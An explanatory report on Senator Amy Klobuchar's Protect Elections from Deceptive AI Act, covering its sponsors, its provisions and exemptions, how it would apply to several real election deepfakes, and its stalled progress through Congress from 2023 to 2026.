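# The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act: Amy Klobuchar's bill against AI deepfakes of federal candidates

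## The gap in federal law and the senators who wrote the bill

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act is a United States Senate bill that would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made images, audio or video of candidates for federal office to influence an election or raise money. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced it with one other Democrat and two Republicans on 12 September 2023, and reintroduced it on 31 March 2025. A candidate shown in such material could sue to stop its distribution and recover damages. As of December 2026 the bill has not become law. The first version lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. In June 2026 the bill tracker LegisLetter, in *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, showed no action on the second version since its referral to committee on 31 March 2025.

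The 2023 version is S. 2770 and the 2025 version is S. 1213. Both would add a section to the Federal Election Campaign Act, the 1971 law on money and advertising in federal elections. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which has six commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, enforces that law. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that it seems to show a person saying or doing something they did not. The bill calls deepfakes "deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media". It would protect only "covered individuals", meaning candidates for federal office, so it would not protect a candidate for governor or a county election official. "Federal election activity", a term from the 1971 law, here means a public communication that names a federal candidate and supports or attacks a candidate for that office.

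### What federal law said about faked candidates

The Federal Election Campaign Act regulates political advertising mostly through disclosure. Many ads must name their sponsor, but that doesn't show whether the footage is real. A political committee could meet this requirement and still run a fake video of an opponent. In 2023, no federal statute specifically addressed election deepfakes.

The closest thing to a ban was the act's provision on "fraudulent misrepresentation", which the Federal Election Commission summarized in *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024). One part forbids candidates, their employees and agents, and organizations they control from pretending to speak, write or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The commission takes "damaging" to mean communications meant to suppress votes for the candidate or party being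 impersonated. The other part applies to everyone but covers only fundraising. It forbids pretending to speak for a candidate or party in order to solicit contributions.

The misrepresentation ban covers only candidates, their agents and people soliciting contributions, so it does not apply to someone with no tie to a campaign who posts a fabricated video of a senator and asks for no money. At a September 2023 hearing, which the Senate Rules Committee published as *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023), Klobuchar described a Twitter video in which a fake Senator Elizabeth Warren said that people from the opposing party should not be able to vote. Nearly 200,000 users saw it in a week. The ban would have applied to that video only if its maker worked for a rival candidate or was seeking donations.

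Fakes made by campaigns are a harder case. The ban plainly covers a campaign that sends out a damaging message in its opponent's name. It is less clear whether the ban covers a campaign that puts invented words in the opponent's mouth in an ad carrying the campaign's own name, since the campaign is then lying about its opponent without claiming to speak for them. The question already mattered in practice by the summer of 2023, when faked images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci had appeared in the Republican presidential contest.

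Trevor Potter, a Republican former chairman of the FEC and founder of the Campaign Legal Center, described several possible fixes to the committee. The FEC could state by rule that the existing ban includes AI. Congress could then extend the ban from candidates to anyone who fraudulently claims to speak for a candidate, pass a separate law against using AI for electoral fraud, and require disclosure when AI has materially altered or falsified election material. Potter thought these measures could work together. Klobuchar's bill corresponds to the separate AI law. It also lets the targeted candidate go directly to federal court, which Potter had listed as an option because, he said, the FEC's enforcement process is often gridlocked and slow.

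One witness, Neil Chilson, a researcher at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a think tank at Utah State University, did not think AI had created a gap that needed a new law. He argued that AI would produce more political speech without changing the ratio of truth to deception. Malicious actors, he said, already had selective editing and Photoshop, which are cheap and work well enough, and the hard part for them is distributing a falsehood. This is a fair reason not to expect much from a ban limited to AI, but it does less to show that existing law was adequate. The 1971 act does not cover deepfakes or crudely edited videos from an unaffiliated person, and Klobuchar's bill would not cover the edited videos either, because it applies only to media made with AI.

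### The petition to the FEC

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, tried to close part of the gap through the FEC rather than Congress. The FEC declined its original request, and Klobuchar told the Rules Committee that the commission had deadlocked on the issue earlier that summer. Public Citizen petitioned again on 13 July 2023, responding to the commission's reasons for declining and arguing that the FEC did have authority over deepfakes.

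Public Citizen requested a fairly modest rule stating that the misrepresentation ban applies when candidates or their agents use deliberately false AI-generated content to misrepresent other candidates or parties. An ad would have stayed legal if it disclosed clearly and conspicuously that AI had generated the content and that the events were not real. The petition sought to amend only the half of the regulation that governs candidates and their agents. Even if it had fully succeeded, independent groups and private individuals could still have circulated deepfakes, as long as they did not use them to raise money by posing as a campaign.

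The FEC invited public comment on the petition in August 2023 and received more than 2,000 responses from members of Congress, party committees, advocacy groups of various leanings and citizens. Opinion was divided. The Institute for Free Speech sent a late comment in January, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), urging the commission to deny the petition and to consider the role generative AI had played in the presidential campaign since the comment period closed.

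On 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the general election, the commissioners voted not to begin a rulemaking and instead adopted an interpretive rule, which states how an agency reads existing law. Four of the six commissioners submitted the draft in a memorandum, *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. 30124* (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024). The rule passed 5–1, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, published by the political consultants' association AAPC.

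The Federal Election Commission's rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), describes the statute as "technology neutral". A campaign that fraudulently speaks in its opponent's name breaks the law whether it uses AI, a forged signature or an altered document. The test is still whether the actor fraudulently claims to act for another candidate or party. The rule made clear that the ban covers AI impersonation, but it did not extend the ban to new people or address deepfakes of an opponent that a campaign runs under its own name. It also does not bind the commission or the public. The commission said it would apply the statute to particular technologies case by case.

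Public Citizen had already attacked the draft in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, in which its co-president Robert Weissman said the commission was preparing to "punt on a simple request". Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), who helped write the rule, called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124* and hoped that Congress would move forward on the bipartisan bills that the Senate Rules Committee had approved. One of those bills was S. 2770, which an objection on the Senate floor had already stopped once.

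### The sponsors

Klobuchar announced the bill at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, where she called it "hot off the presses", MeriTalk reported. Her more important position was chair of the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, which she held in 2023 and 2024. That committee handles federal election and campaign finance law, and it received the bill. As chair, she could give the bill a hearing, which she did 15 days after introducing it, and schedule a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

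In the joint announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2023), Klobuchar said the country needed "rules of the road" against fraudulent AI content in campaign ads, whichever party it hurt. At the Rules Committee hearing, she argued that voters would not be able to tell whether they were watching their own candidate, the opposing candidate or neither, which she called untenable in a democracy.

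Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and a conservative critic of technology companies, was the lead Republican sponsor and the senior Republican on the subcommittee where Klobuchar announced the bill. The two had worked on it together for two months, and she joked to the Rules Committee about how unlikely the pairing looked. Hawley explained the bill differently than she did, as a way to protect Americans from manipulation by AI companies, and said that elections "belong to the people, not the tech companies". The bill fits Klobuchar's account better, since it forbids distribution by any "person, political committee, or other entity" and places no special duty on the firms that build AI systems. Hawley's sponsorship did help Klobuchar defend the bill against criticism from the right. When a Republican colleague called it too broad in July 2024, she replied that Hawley would not have put his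 name to a bill like that.

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property. He called deceptive AI content a new threat to American democracy and said he wanted to protect federal elections by restricting its use.

The other original Republican was Susan Collins of Maine, the vice chair of the Appropriations Committee, whom Klobuchar presented to the Senate as a moderate. Collins said in 2023 that the bill would strengthen the integrity of elections while protecting First Amendment rights. She repeated both points in *Senator Collins, Bipartisan Group Introduce Bill to Ban Deceptive AI-Generated Content*, which her office issued in 2025, and added that voters should not be "manipulated by purposely misleading AI-generated content". After robocalls in early 2024 imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not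 to vote, Collins and Klobuchar wrote to the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports state and local election offices. The agency voted unanimously in February 2024 to let those offices spend federal election money on countering AI-generated disinformation.

Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, joined within about two weeks of the bill's introduction and was among the senators who introduced S. 1213 in 2025. The 2023 announcement came before he joined and includes statements only from the first four senators. Of these five, only Bennet and Klobuchar sat on the Rules Committee. None of the committee's eight Republican members in September 2023 sponsored the bill, which points to a weakness in its bipartisan backing. The committee's senior Republican, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, was the senator who objected on the floor the following year.

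There is good evidence that Pete Ricketts, Fischer's fellow Nebraska Republican, cosponsored S. 2770, but he may have withdrawn in spring 2024. The tracker LegiScan, in *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, lists him as a cosponsor. Klobuchar told the Rules Committee on 27 September 2023 that he had joined, and her office named him again in a March 2024 release, *Klobuchar, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines for Election Offices*. His name is missing from the sponsors on the May 2024 print of S. 2770, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), which does include Bennet, but the omission alone does not prove that he withdrew. He did not return as a cosponsor in 2025. The sponsor line of S. 1213, in the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), names only Klobuchar, Hawley, Coons, Collins and Bennet, and LegisLetter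 listed no further cosponsors in June 2026.

### Support from outside the Senate

Klobuchar gave her fullest list of supporters in a floor speech on 31 July 2024, printed in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024). The list included more than 40 national security experts and former government officials, among them former defense secretaries Chuck Hagel, a Republican, and Leon Panetta, a Democrat. Potter and the technology companies OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce had also endorsed the bill. In the House, Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, and Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, led a companion bill.

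A month earlier, on 27 June, the League of Women Voters (2024) and more than 50 partner organizations had written to the Senate's majority and minority leaders. They endorsed S. 2770 and two related bills from the Rules Committee and asked for a quick floor vote.

AI companies backed the ban even though its lead Republican sponsor presented it as a defense against AI companies. Klobuchar said they wanted legal backing for removing fakes, so they could say that a video is a deepfake and that "there is a law that says we have to take it down". This is a sponsor's account of her supporters' motives, and it somewhat overstates what the bill does. The bill lets candidates ask a court for an order against distribution but sets up no procedure for demanding removal from a company directly. Microsoft endorsed S. 2770 shortly after its introduction, according to Tech Policy Press's *Protect Elections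 From Deceptive AI Act*.

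## What the bill bans, what it exempts and who could sue

S. 1213 would add a section a few pages long to the Federal Election Campaign Act. The section does not define some of its key terms, and the outcomes of real cases often depend on those terms.

### What counts as deceptive

The definition in the U.S. Senate text covers only images, audio and video, so it excludes fabricated letters and news articles. The item must appear authentic and be made with machine learning or a computing technique at least as complex. AI may have generated the whole item or altered a real one by replacing or superimposing content.

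Common editing software now uses machine learning to clean up sound or sharpen a picture, so the use of AI alone doesn't show that a recording or image is deceptive. The bill therefore also considers how a reasonable person would understand it. If an original exists, a court could ask whether the altered version gives a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" of what someone looked like, said or did. Changing a senator's answer from yes to no would do that, but removing background noise from a speech would not.

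An item also meets the test if a reasonable person would believe it accurately shows "any appearance, speech, or expressive conduct" of someone who did not behave that way. This wording covers scenes invented by AI, which have no original. It also covers many altered recordings and does not require a fundamental difference, so the word "fundamentally" may limit the bill less than it seems to.

The reasonable person must consider the item's qualities and "the nature of the distribution channel". Visible flaws would matter, as would whether the item appeared on a comedy account or a campaign's official feed. In May 2023 Donald Trump mocked Ron DeSantis's campaign launch with a fake recording in which apparently AI-generated voices imitated DeSantis, Elon Musk, Adolf Hitler and Satan, according to NPR's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023). No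 reasonable listener would have believed the recording, so it would fall outside the bill's definition even without the exemption for parody.

The bill defines "deceptive" AI-generated media but bans "materially deceptive" media, without defining "materially". The word may be redundant, but a court that tries to give every word some effect could require the deception to matter to a voter. That reading would allow fakes that invent only something trivial, which the definition's phrase "any appearance" would otherwise cover.

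### The ban

The bill bars any person or entity from knowingly distributing such media to influence an election or solicit funds. The ban applies to private individuals as well as campaigns, which closes the largest gap in the existing misrepresentation rule. It covers only distribution, so someone who makes a deepfake but never shares it does not violate it.

"Knowingly" could mean that distributors must know the item is fake, or only that they must know they are distributing it. The first reading is more natural and would protect people who share a deepfake because they believe it. It would also require a candidate to prove what the distributor knew.

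The deepfake must either be "of a covered individual", meaning a federal candidate, or form part of a federal election activity. Under the 1971 act, a person generally becomes a candidate after raising or spending more than $5,000 on a federal race. The second condition also covers fakes of people who are not candidates, such as an ad in which an invented police chief accuses a House candidate of a crime.

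That route is narrow online, because federal election activity here requires a "public communication". The eCFR's *Public communication* defines the term to include broadcasts, newspapers, mass mailings and telephone banks, but online it includes only material that someone has paid to place or promote on another person's site or platform. The bill would therefore not ban a free post on X of the fake police chief, but it would ban a free post of a fake candidate, since the ban on deepfakes "of a covered individual" does not depend on payment.

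The bill's reach depends heavily on the purpose requirement because the bill sets no time window. The heading of its second section contains the words "prior to election", but the ban itself has no start date and would apply even several years before a vote. By contrast, Klobuchar's home state of Minnesota bans deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election, as she told the Senate in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024). The fundraising purpose is also broad because the bill does not limit "soliciting funds" to political donations. The ban might therefore cover a swindler who uses a deepfake of a senator to collect for a bogus charity.

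Flattering fakes can also break the ban. NPR noted that Trump had shared an AI-generated image of himself praying. Such an image fits the bill's wording if a reasonable person would take it for a photograph and the candidate shares it to win votes. The bill has no exception for fakes that the candidate commissions or consents to, but a lawsuit is unlikely when the person in the picture distributed it.

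A label does not excuse an ordinary distributor either. The rule that Public Citizen requested from the FEC would have made a campaign's deepfake legal if it carried a clear disclosure. Under S. 1213, a label matters only as one of the qualities that a reasonable person would consider. A large, constant notice that the footage is fake might prevent anyone from believing it, while a faint one in a corner might not. The bill sets no standard for a label's size, wording or duration.

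### News and satire

Broadcasters, cable and satellite companies and streaming services may show a deepfake as part of genuine news coverage if they clearly acknowledge questions about its authenticity. The average viewer or listener must be able to read or hear the acknowledgment easily. The condition is stricter for newspapers, magazines and online publications that routinely carry general news, which must clearly state that the item does not accurately represent the candidate's speech or conduct.

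The difference would matter when a story first breaks. A television station could show a suspicious video and report that nobody had confirmed it. A newspaper that published the video with the same caveat would not qualify for its exception, because it had not called the video false. The newspaper would probably still be safe under the wording of the ban itself, since it would be trying to inform readers rather than influence an election and would not yet know that the video was fake. But a hostile candidate could dispute its purpose.

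The exception for broadcasters does not cover paid advertising, because a station that runs a campaign's deepfake as a commercial is not showing it as news. Federal communications law generally forbids stations to censor ads from legally qualified candidates, and S. 1213 does not address the conflict. A station could argue that it aired the ad because the law required it to, not to influence the election. The exception for publications is not limited to news coverage, so a newspaper or news site could apparently run a deepfake as a paid ad if it clearly stated that the ad was inaccurate.

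The bill also exempts media that "constitutes satire or parody", without defining either word or requiring a label. Satire that a reasonable person would recognize as a joke usually falls outside the definition of deceptive media already, so the exemption matters most for satire that a reasonable person could mistake for the truth, which is also the kind most likely to mislead voters. Distributors have an incentive to claim afterward that a deepfake was satire, and the bill does not specify whether a court should consider the maker's intention, the audience's reaction or the content alone.

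### Lawsuits and the FEC

Only a covered individual can sue under the bill, and the deepfake must include that candidate's voice or likeness or be about that candidate. In the earlier example, the House candidate could sue over the invented police chief's accusation. If the ad had imitated a real police chief, the chief could not sue under the bill. Neither could voters deceived by a deepfake or election officials impersonated in one.

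The candidate could ask a court to prohibit further distribution. These cases would get precedence under the ordinary rules of federal civil procedure, but the bill sets no deadline for a decision. The candidate could also seek general damages, for harm such as lost reputation, and special damages, for specific financial losses. The bill sets no minimum award, so a candidate who could not show much harm might win very little. The court may order the losing side to pay the legal fees of the "prevailing party", so a candidate who sues and loses could have to pay the distributor's lawyers.

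A plaintiff must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. This standard is higher than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but lower than the criminal one. It would be hardest to meet on the defendant's knowledge and purpose, because a candidate may have little direct evidence of either.

The bill does not expressly require platforms to remove anything. A platform is an "entity" and could be said to distribute what its users post, but a candidate would have to show that the company did so knowingly and in order to influence an election or solicit funds. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which S. 1213 does not amend, would be another obstacle because it shields platforms from most civil claims over users' posts. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), Klobuchar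 told the Senate that companies wanted a law requiring removal. She later described the bill's effect more accurately, saying that platforms would be able to "point to a Federal law" and say that a fake was not acceptable.

The FEC could probably enforce the ban as well. S. 1213 does not mention the commission, but the ban would become part of the 1971 act, whose general enforcement provisions would then apply to it. Voters and election officials could not sue under the new section, but they could file a complaint with the FEC, as anyone may. The commission can investigate, negotiate a penalty and go to court. In court, it would apparently face the same burden of proof as a candidate, because the bill applies the clear and convincing standard to "any civil action" alleging a violation.

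Criminal prosecution would be possible in fewer cases. The act's main criminal provision covers knowing and willful violations that involve contributions, donations or expenditures of at least $2,000 in a calendar year. Prosecutors could use it against an expensive advertising campaign based on a deepfake, but probably not against someone who made a video at home and posted it for free.

For most of the time since Klobuchar reintroduced the bill, the FEC could not have enforced it. Enforcement actions need four votes, and the commission lost its quorum in spring 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that the commission had only two members and a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. On 7 December 2026 the Senate was preparing to vote on two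 Republican nominees who would bring the membership to four, which would let any one member block a case. Under these conditions, a candidate's right to go directly to court would be more valuable than the bill's text suggests.

### Five deepfakes under the bill

**Trump and Fauci.** On 5 June 2023 the DeSantis campaign's rapid response account posted a video attacking Trump for supporting Anthony Fauci, who had helped lead the federal response to COVID-19. The video included a collage of the two men, with three real photographs from March 2020 and three apparently AI-generated images of them embracing. The fakes had blurred hair, odd hands and nonsense lettering on the White House backdrop.

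The outcome would depend mainly on whether a reasonable person would have believed the images, and Trump would have had a good case despite their flaws. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that mixing real and fake pictures was "particularly sneaky" because the real ones could lend credibility to the others. Futurism reported that the video also labeled this material "Real Life Trump" to distinguish it from clips of his reality show. Someone familiar with the DeSantis operation defended the video as a social media post rather than an ad. That would not help under S. 1213, because Trump was a candidate and the bill's ban on deepfakes of candidates covers unpaid posts. A better defense, if true, would be that the campaign's staff did not know the pictures were fake.

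On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. The message told them to save their vote for November and warned that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Trump. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script and arranged 9,581 calls. He paid an acquaintance $150 to make the recording with commercially available voice software.

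This case would depend on Kramer's purpose. He testified at his criminal trial that he wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI. The script is strong evidence that he also meant to influence the primary, since it gave likely Democratic voters a reason to stay home. His other defenses would be weaker under the bill than they were in state court. His lawyers said that the message never named Biden and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). S. 1213 requires only that a federal candidate's voice appear, and Biden was running for re-election nationally. The jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 state charges, which concerned voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

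Even a successful suit might have achieved little. Kramer had asked for the calls to start at 6:15 in the evening, and the last one went out at 7:12, so no court could have stopped them in time. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate and would have struggled to show a large loss. The voters who received the calls could not have sued under the bill. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, but for transmitting a false caller ID, which would have been illegal with any message. He told the Associated Press he would not pay.

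In late July 2024, Elon Musk reposted a video that used many of the visuals from Kamala Harris's first campaign ad but replaced the narration with an AI imitation of her voice. The voice called her a "diversity hire" who did not know how to run the country. The YouTuber who made the video had labeled it a parody, but Musk's post carried only the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. The post had more than 123 million views by X's count when *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (Swenson, 2024) was published. Euronews (2024) reported that Musk later reposted the video with the original parody caption.

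The satire exemption decides whether the ban would cover the video. Klobuchar told the Senate that the video was a parody and "wouldn't fall under the deepfake ban", though she thought it should carry a disclaimer, which her separate bill S. 3875 would have required. Her view fits the text, which exempts the media itself and does not require each person who shares it to repeat the label. But a sponsor's opinion does not bind a court, and informed viewers disagreed about how people would interpret the video. Farid expected most people not to believe the voice was Harris's, while Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was certain that most would not assume it was a joke. Klobuchar worried about people who watched only a few sentences. If Weissman was right, the exemption would protect a video that fooled most of its audience.

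**The Schumer ad.** On 17 October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee posted a 30-second video on X and YouTube in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, repeated "Every day gets better for us" and grinned. Schumer had said those words to Punchbowl News, which published them only in writing. He had also explained that Democrats had prepared for the shutdown by planning to focus on health care. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) described a small, transparent mark in the corner reading "AI GENERATED", and YouTube added its own notice of altered or synthetic content.

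Schumer would first have to show that he was a candidate, since his seat is not up for election until 2028. Senators often raise more than $5,000 for their next race years in advance, so he may well have qualified. The court would then have to decide whether the video was "materially" deceptive and whether its label was adequate. The committee's communications director said that "these are Chuck Schumer's own words", which is a reasonable answer to a charge of inventing a quotation. But the bill also covers appearance and expressive conduct, and the grin, the delivery and the repetition were all AI-generated. They made a remark about political strategy look like delight at the shutdown. Farid thought the label was neither clear nor obvious to people scrolling through social media. A court might treat the two postings differently, because the bill takes the distribution channel into account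 and viewers on YouTube also had the platform's notice.

Klobuchar was herself the target of a deepfake after she helped lead a Senate hearing on data privacy on 30 July 2025. Someone altered footage of the hearing so that she seemed to make vulgar remarks about a jeans ad featuring the actress Sydney Sweeney and to complain that Democrats were "too fat to wear jeans or too ugly to go outside". A clip on X drew more than a million views. Her office reprinted much of her New York Times op-ed about it in *ICYMI*. TikTok took the video down and Meta labeled it as AI, while X refused to do either and suggested that she try to get other users to add a note.

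The video probably meets the definition of deceptive media, since comparing it with the real hearing footage would show how completely her speech had been changed. Klobuchar wrote that it looked and sounded very real and that some people clearly believed it, although the maker could plead satire. It would be harder to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the video was meant to influence an election rather than to ridicule her. Even if she still counted as a candidate, she had won re-election in November 2024 and would not face Senate voters again until 2030. In the op-ed she called for the NO FAKES Act, a separate bill that would let people demand that social media companies remove deepfakes of their voice or likeness, whether or not they are running for office.

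## How the bill changed and what became of it, 2023 to 2026

Klobuchar introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act as S. 2770 on 12 September 2023. The Rules Committee held a hearing that month but did not vote on the bill until May 2024. The Senate came closest to passing it on 31 July 2024, when a single objection stopped it.

By then Klobuchar had revised the bill. At the markup on 15 May 2024 she offered a substitute, an amendment that replaces a bill's whole text. The U.S. Senate print from that day contains both versions, and most of the wording is identical. The substitute kept the exemptions for news and satire, the candidate's right to sue and the burden of proof. It deleted a clause on defamation, redefined the technology covered and reworded the ban.

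### The rewrite of May 2024

Under the 2023 text, a violation of the ban would have counted as "defamation per se" in a defamation suit. Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and the person suing often has to prove a specific loss, such as a canceled contract. Defamation per se covers a few kinds of statement, such as a false accusation of a serious crime, from which courts presume harm.

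The defamation clause fitted badly with the rest of the bill. A flattering fake, such as a picture of a candidate at prayer, could have counted as defamation per se without hurting the candidate's reputation. But the clause did not mention candidates, so it might have helped people who cannot sue under the bill. For example, a police chief imitated in an attack ad could have relied on it in an ordinary defamation suit.

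Candidates lost less when Klobuchar removed it. The bill still let them seek damages for lost reputation, and they could still sue for defamation under state law. Klobuchar also continued to describe the bill in terms of defamation. According to the Congressional Record for 31 July 2024, more than two months after the deletion, she told the Senate that it would let "the defamed candidate" sue.

The 2023 text covered any "product of artificial intelligence or machine learning" and did not define artificial intelligence. People use that term for many kinds of software, including programs that follow fixed rules rather than learning from data. The substitute requires AI technology that uses machine learning or "any other computational processing techniques of similar or greater complexity", but it has no measure of complexity. A maker of conventional editing software would have trouble telling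 from either version whether its product was covered.

The new definition also lists "natural learning processing", almost certainly a slip for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The slip should not matter in court because the list is open-ended. The wording remains in S. 1213, the version Klobuchar reintroduced.

The third change is in how the bill describes the distributor's aim. The 2023 text banned distribution "with the intent to" influence an election or solicit funds, and the substitute bans it "for the purpose of" doing so. In some areas of law, people intend a result if they know it is practically certain to follow, even if they want something else. Purpose usually means what they are trying to achieve. Someone who posts a deepfake to earn advertising revenue, knowing it will also sway voters, would therefore have a somewhat better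 defense under the newer wording.

The Federal Election Campaign Act also uses the phrase "for the purpose of influencing" an election, in its definitions of contributions and expenditures. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court read the phrase narrowly for spending by people and groups other than candidates and political committees, limiting it to messages that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat. A defendant could ask a court to read Klobuchar's ban the same way. The ban would then miss many attack ads, which was surely not her aim. A court might well refuse because the bill regulates deception rather than spending.

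### Does the purpose requirement still cover the whole ban?

The ban applies to deepfakes of federal candidates and to deepfakes of anyone used in carrying out a federal election activity. The 2023 text listed candidates first, followed by "or in carrying out a Federal election activity, with the intent to". The comma before "with" made it fairly clear that the intent requirement applied to both. The substitute lists federal election activity first, followed by "or of a covered individual for the purpose of", with no comma before "for".

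Courts sometimes apply a closing phrase only to the words just before it. On that reading, the purpose requirement would cover only deepfakes of candidates. Anyone who knowingly used a deepfake in a federal election activity would break the law, whatever their purpose.

The difference would seldom matter, because a paid message that attacks or supports a federal candidate is usually meant to influence an election. It could matter for a group lobbying on legislation. Suppose that during a budget fight the group pays for an online ad that attacks a senator running for re-election, uses an AI imitation of a hospital director and urges viewers to call the senator's office. The group could say it wanted to change a vote in Congress, but that would be a defense only if the purpose requirement also applied to federal election activity.

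The purpose requirement probably applies to both parts of the ban. "For the purpose of" makes sense only as a description of why someone distributes a deepfake, and the verb "distribute" governs both parts. Courts also tend to read unclear laws that restrict speech narrowly. Still, the 2023 wording was clearer, and restoring its comma would remove most of the doubt.

### The committee vote

The Rules Committee approved S. 2770 by 9 votes to 2, on party lines, according to Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills*. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported that some absent Republicans had also voted no by proxy, and that the official count left those votes out. If all eight Republican members had attended and voted no, the bill would still have passed, by 9 to 8.

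The bill had Republican cosponsors, but none of them sat on the committee, and no Republican there voted for it. Truthdig counted five cosponsors at the time of the markup, one more than the Senate print lists, so Pete Ricketts may not have withdrawn by then.

Klobuchar had said at the markup that she wanted to keep the issue out of the "partisan milieu". The Republicans in the room opposed new rules for campaigns and other speakers but would support advice to officials. The committee also approved her disclaimer bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, by the same 9–2 margin, then voted 11–0 for a bill directing the Election Assistance Commission to write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices.

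Chuck Schumer, who as majority leader largely decided which bills reached the Senate floor, came to the markup and called for quick action. Truthdig took his appearance as a possible sign that he would make the bills a priority.

### The floor attempt in July 2024

The committee's approval put S. 2770 on the Senate calendar. Ending debate on a contested bill can take days and normally requires 60 votes. In 2024, that meant at least nine Republicans, even if every Democrat and allied independent voted yes. S. 2770 had two certain Republican sponsors.

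With less than 100 days until the general election, Klobuchar instead asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. Under her request, the Senate would have taken up the bill, adopted the committee's substitute and passed it in one step, without debate. She told the Senate that 18 states had already passed laws on AI in elections. In May, she and Schumer had said at least 14 had.

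Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, blocked the bill by objecting, mainly on free speech grounds. Klobuchar's request to pass the disclaimer bill also failed that afternoon.

Issue One, an advocacy group whose members had endorsed both bills, said the Senate had "failed to act" and urged it to take up the bills again quickly. The full Senate had not voted on either one. Fischer's objection showed only that one senator was opposed, and S. 2770 might have had majority support. The committee vote is better evidence that it would have struggled to get 60 votes. Without a recorded floor vote, Republicans who neither sponsored the bill nor sat on the committee never had to take a position. S. 2770 lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

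Derek Kilmer and Tony Gonzales introduced a House version, H.R. 8384, on 14 May 2024, the day before the Senate markup. It used Klobuchar's 2023 wording, including the defamation clause. Even if the Senate had passed its new text, the House would have had to accept that text or agree with the Senate on a common version before it could become law. H.R. 8384 went to the Committee on House Administration and lapsed along with the Senate bill.

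### The return in 2025

Klobuchar reintroduced the bill as S. 1213 on 31 March 2025. Its text reproduces the 2024 substitute, so the bill Fischer had blocked came back with no changes to meet her objections. Passing it had become harder because Republicans now controlled the Senate and Klobuchar no longer chaired the Rules Committee.

Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, followed with the House version, H.R. 5272, on 10 September 2025. Kilmer had left Congress by then. The bill's status record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) lists three original cosponsors: Gonzales, the Pennsylvania Republican Brian Fitzpatrick and the Pennsylvania Democrat Chrissy Houlahan. Fitzpatrick and Houlahan had led the House version of the election guidelines bill in 2024. Mark Alford, a Missouri Republican, joined on 9 April 2026, which gave H.R. 5272 three Republican sponsors and two Democratic ones.

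Johnson's bill also uses the 2023 wording, probably because its drafters started from H.R. 8384. The two bills now before Congress share a title but differ on every point Klobuchar changed.

| Version | Technology covered | Wording on the distributor's aim | Is a violation defamation per se? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2770 as introduced, September 2023 | AI or machine learning | "with the intent to" | Yes | Klobuchar replaced the text in May 2024 |
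| S. 2770 as amended, May 2024 | AI that uses machine learning, or techniques at least as complex | "for the purpose of" | No | Passed committee 9–2; Fischer blocked it on the floor; lapsed January 2025 |
| H.R. 8384, May 2024 | AI or machine learning | "with the intent to" | Yes | Lapsed January 2025 |
| S. 1213, March 2025 | Same as the amended S. 2770 | "for the purpose of" | No | No recorded action after referral to committee |
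| H.R. 5272, September 2025 | AI or machine learning | "with the intent to" | Yes | No recorded action after referral to committee |

Neither bill appears to have moved since it was referred to committee. LegiScan, a bill tracker, listed no amendments or further action on S. 1213 in late June 2026, and the House record showed none on H.R. 5272 in April. There is no sign that either committee has taken up its bill since then. Other Democrats have pursued a separate ban, the AI Ads Act, which Adam Schiff and Ro Khanna reintroduced in July 2026, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026).

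### After the 2026 elections

Both bills will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Until then the Senate could still pass S. 1213 by unanimous consent, but Fischer is still a senator and could object again. After that, supporters of the ban will have to introduce it a third time, without two of its original sponsors.

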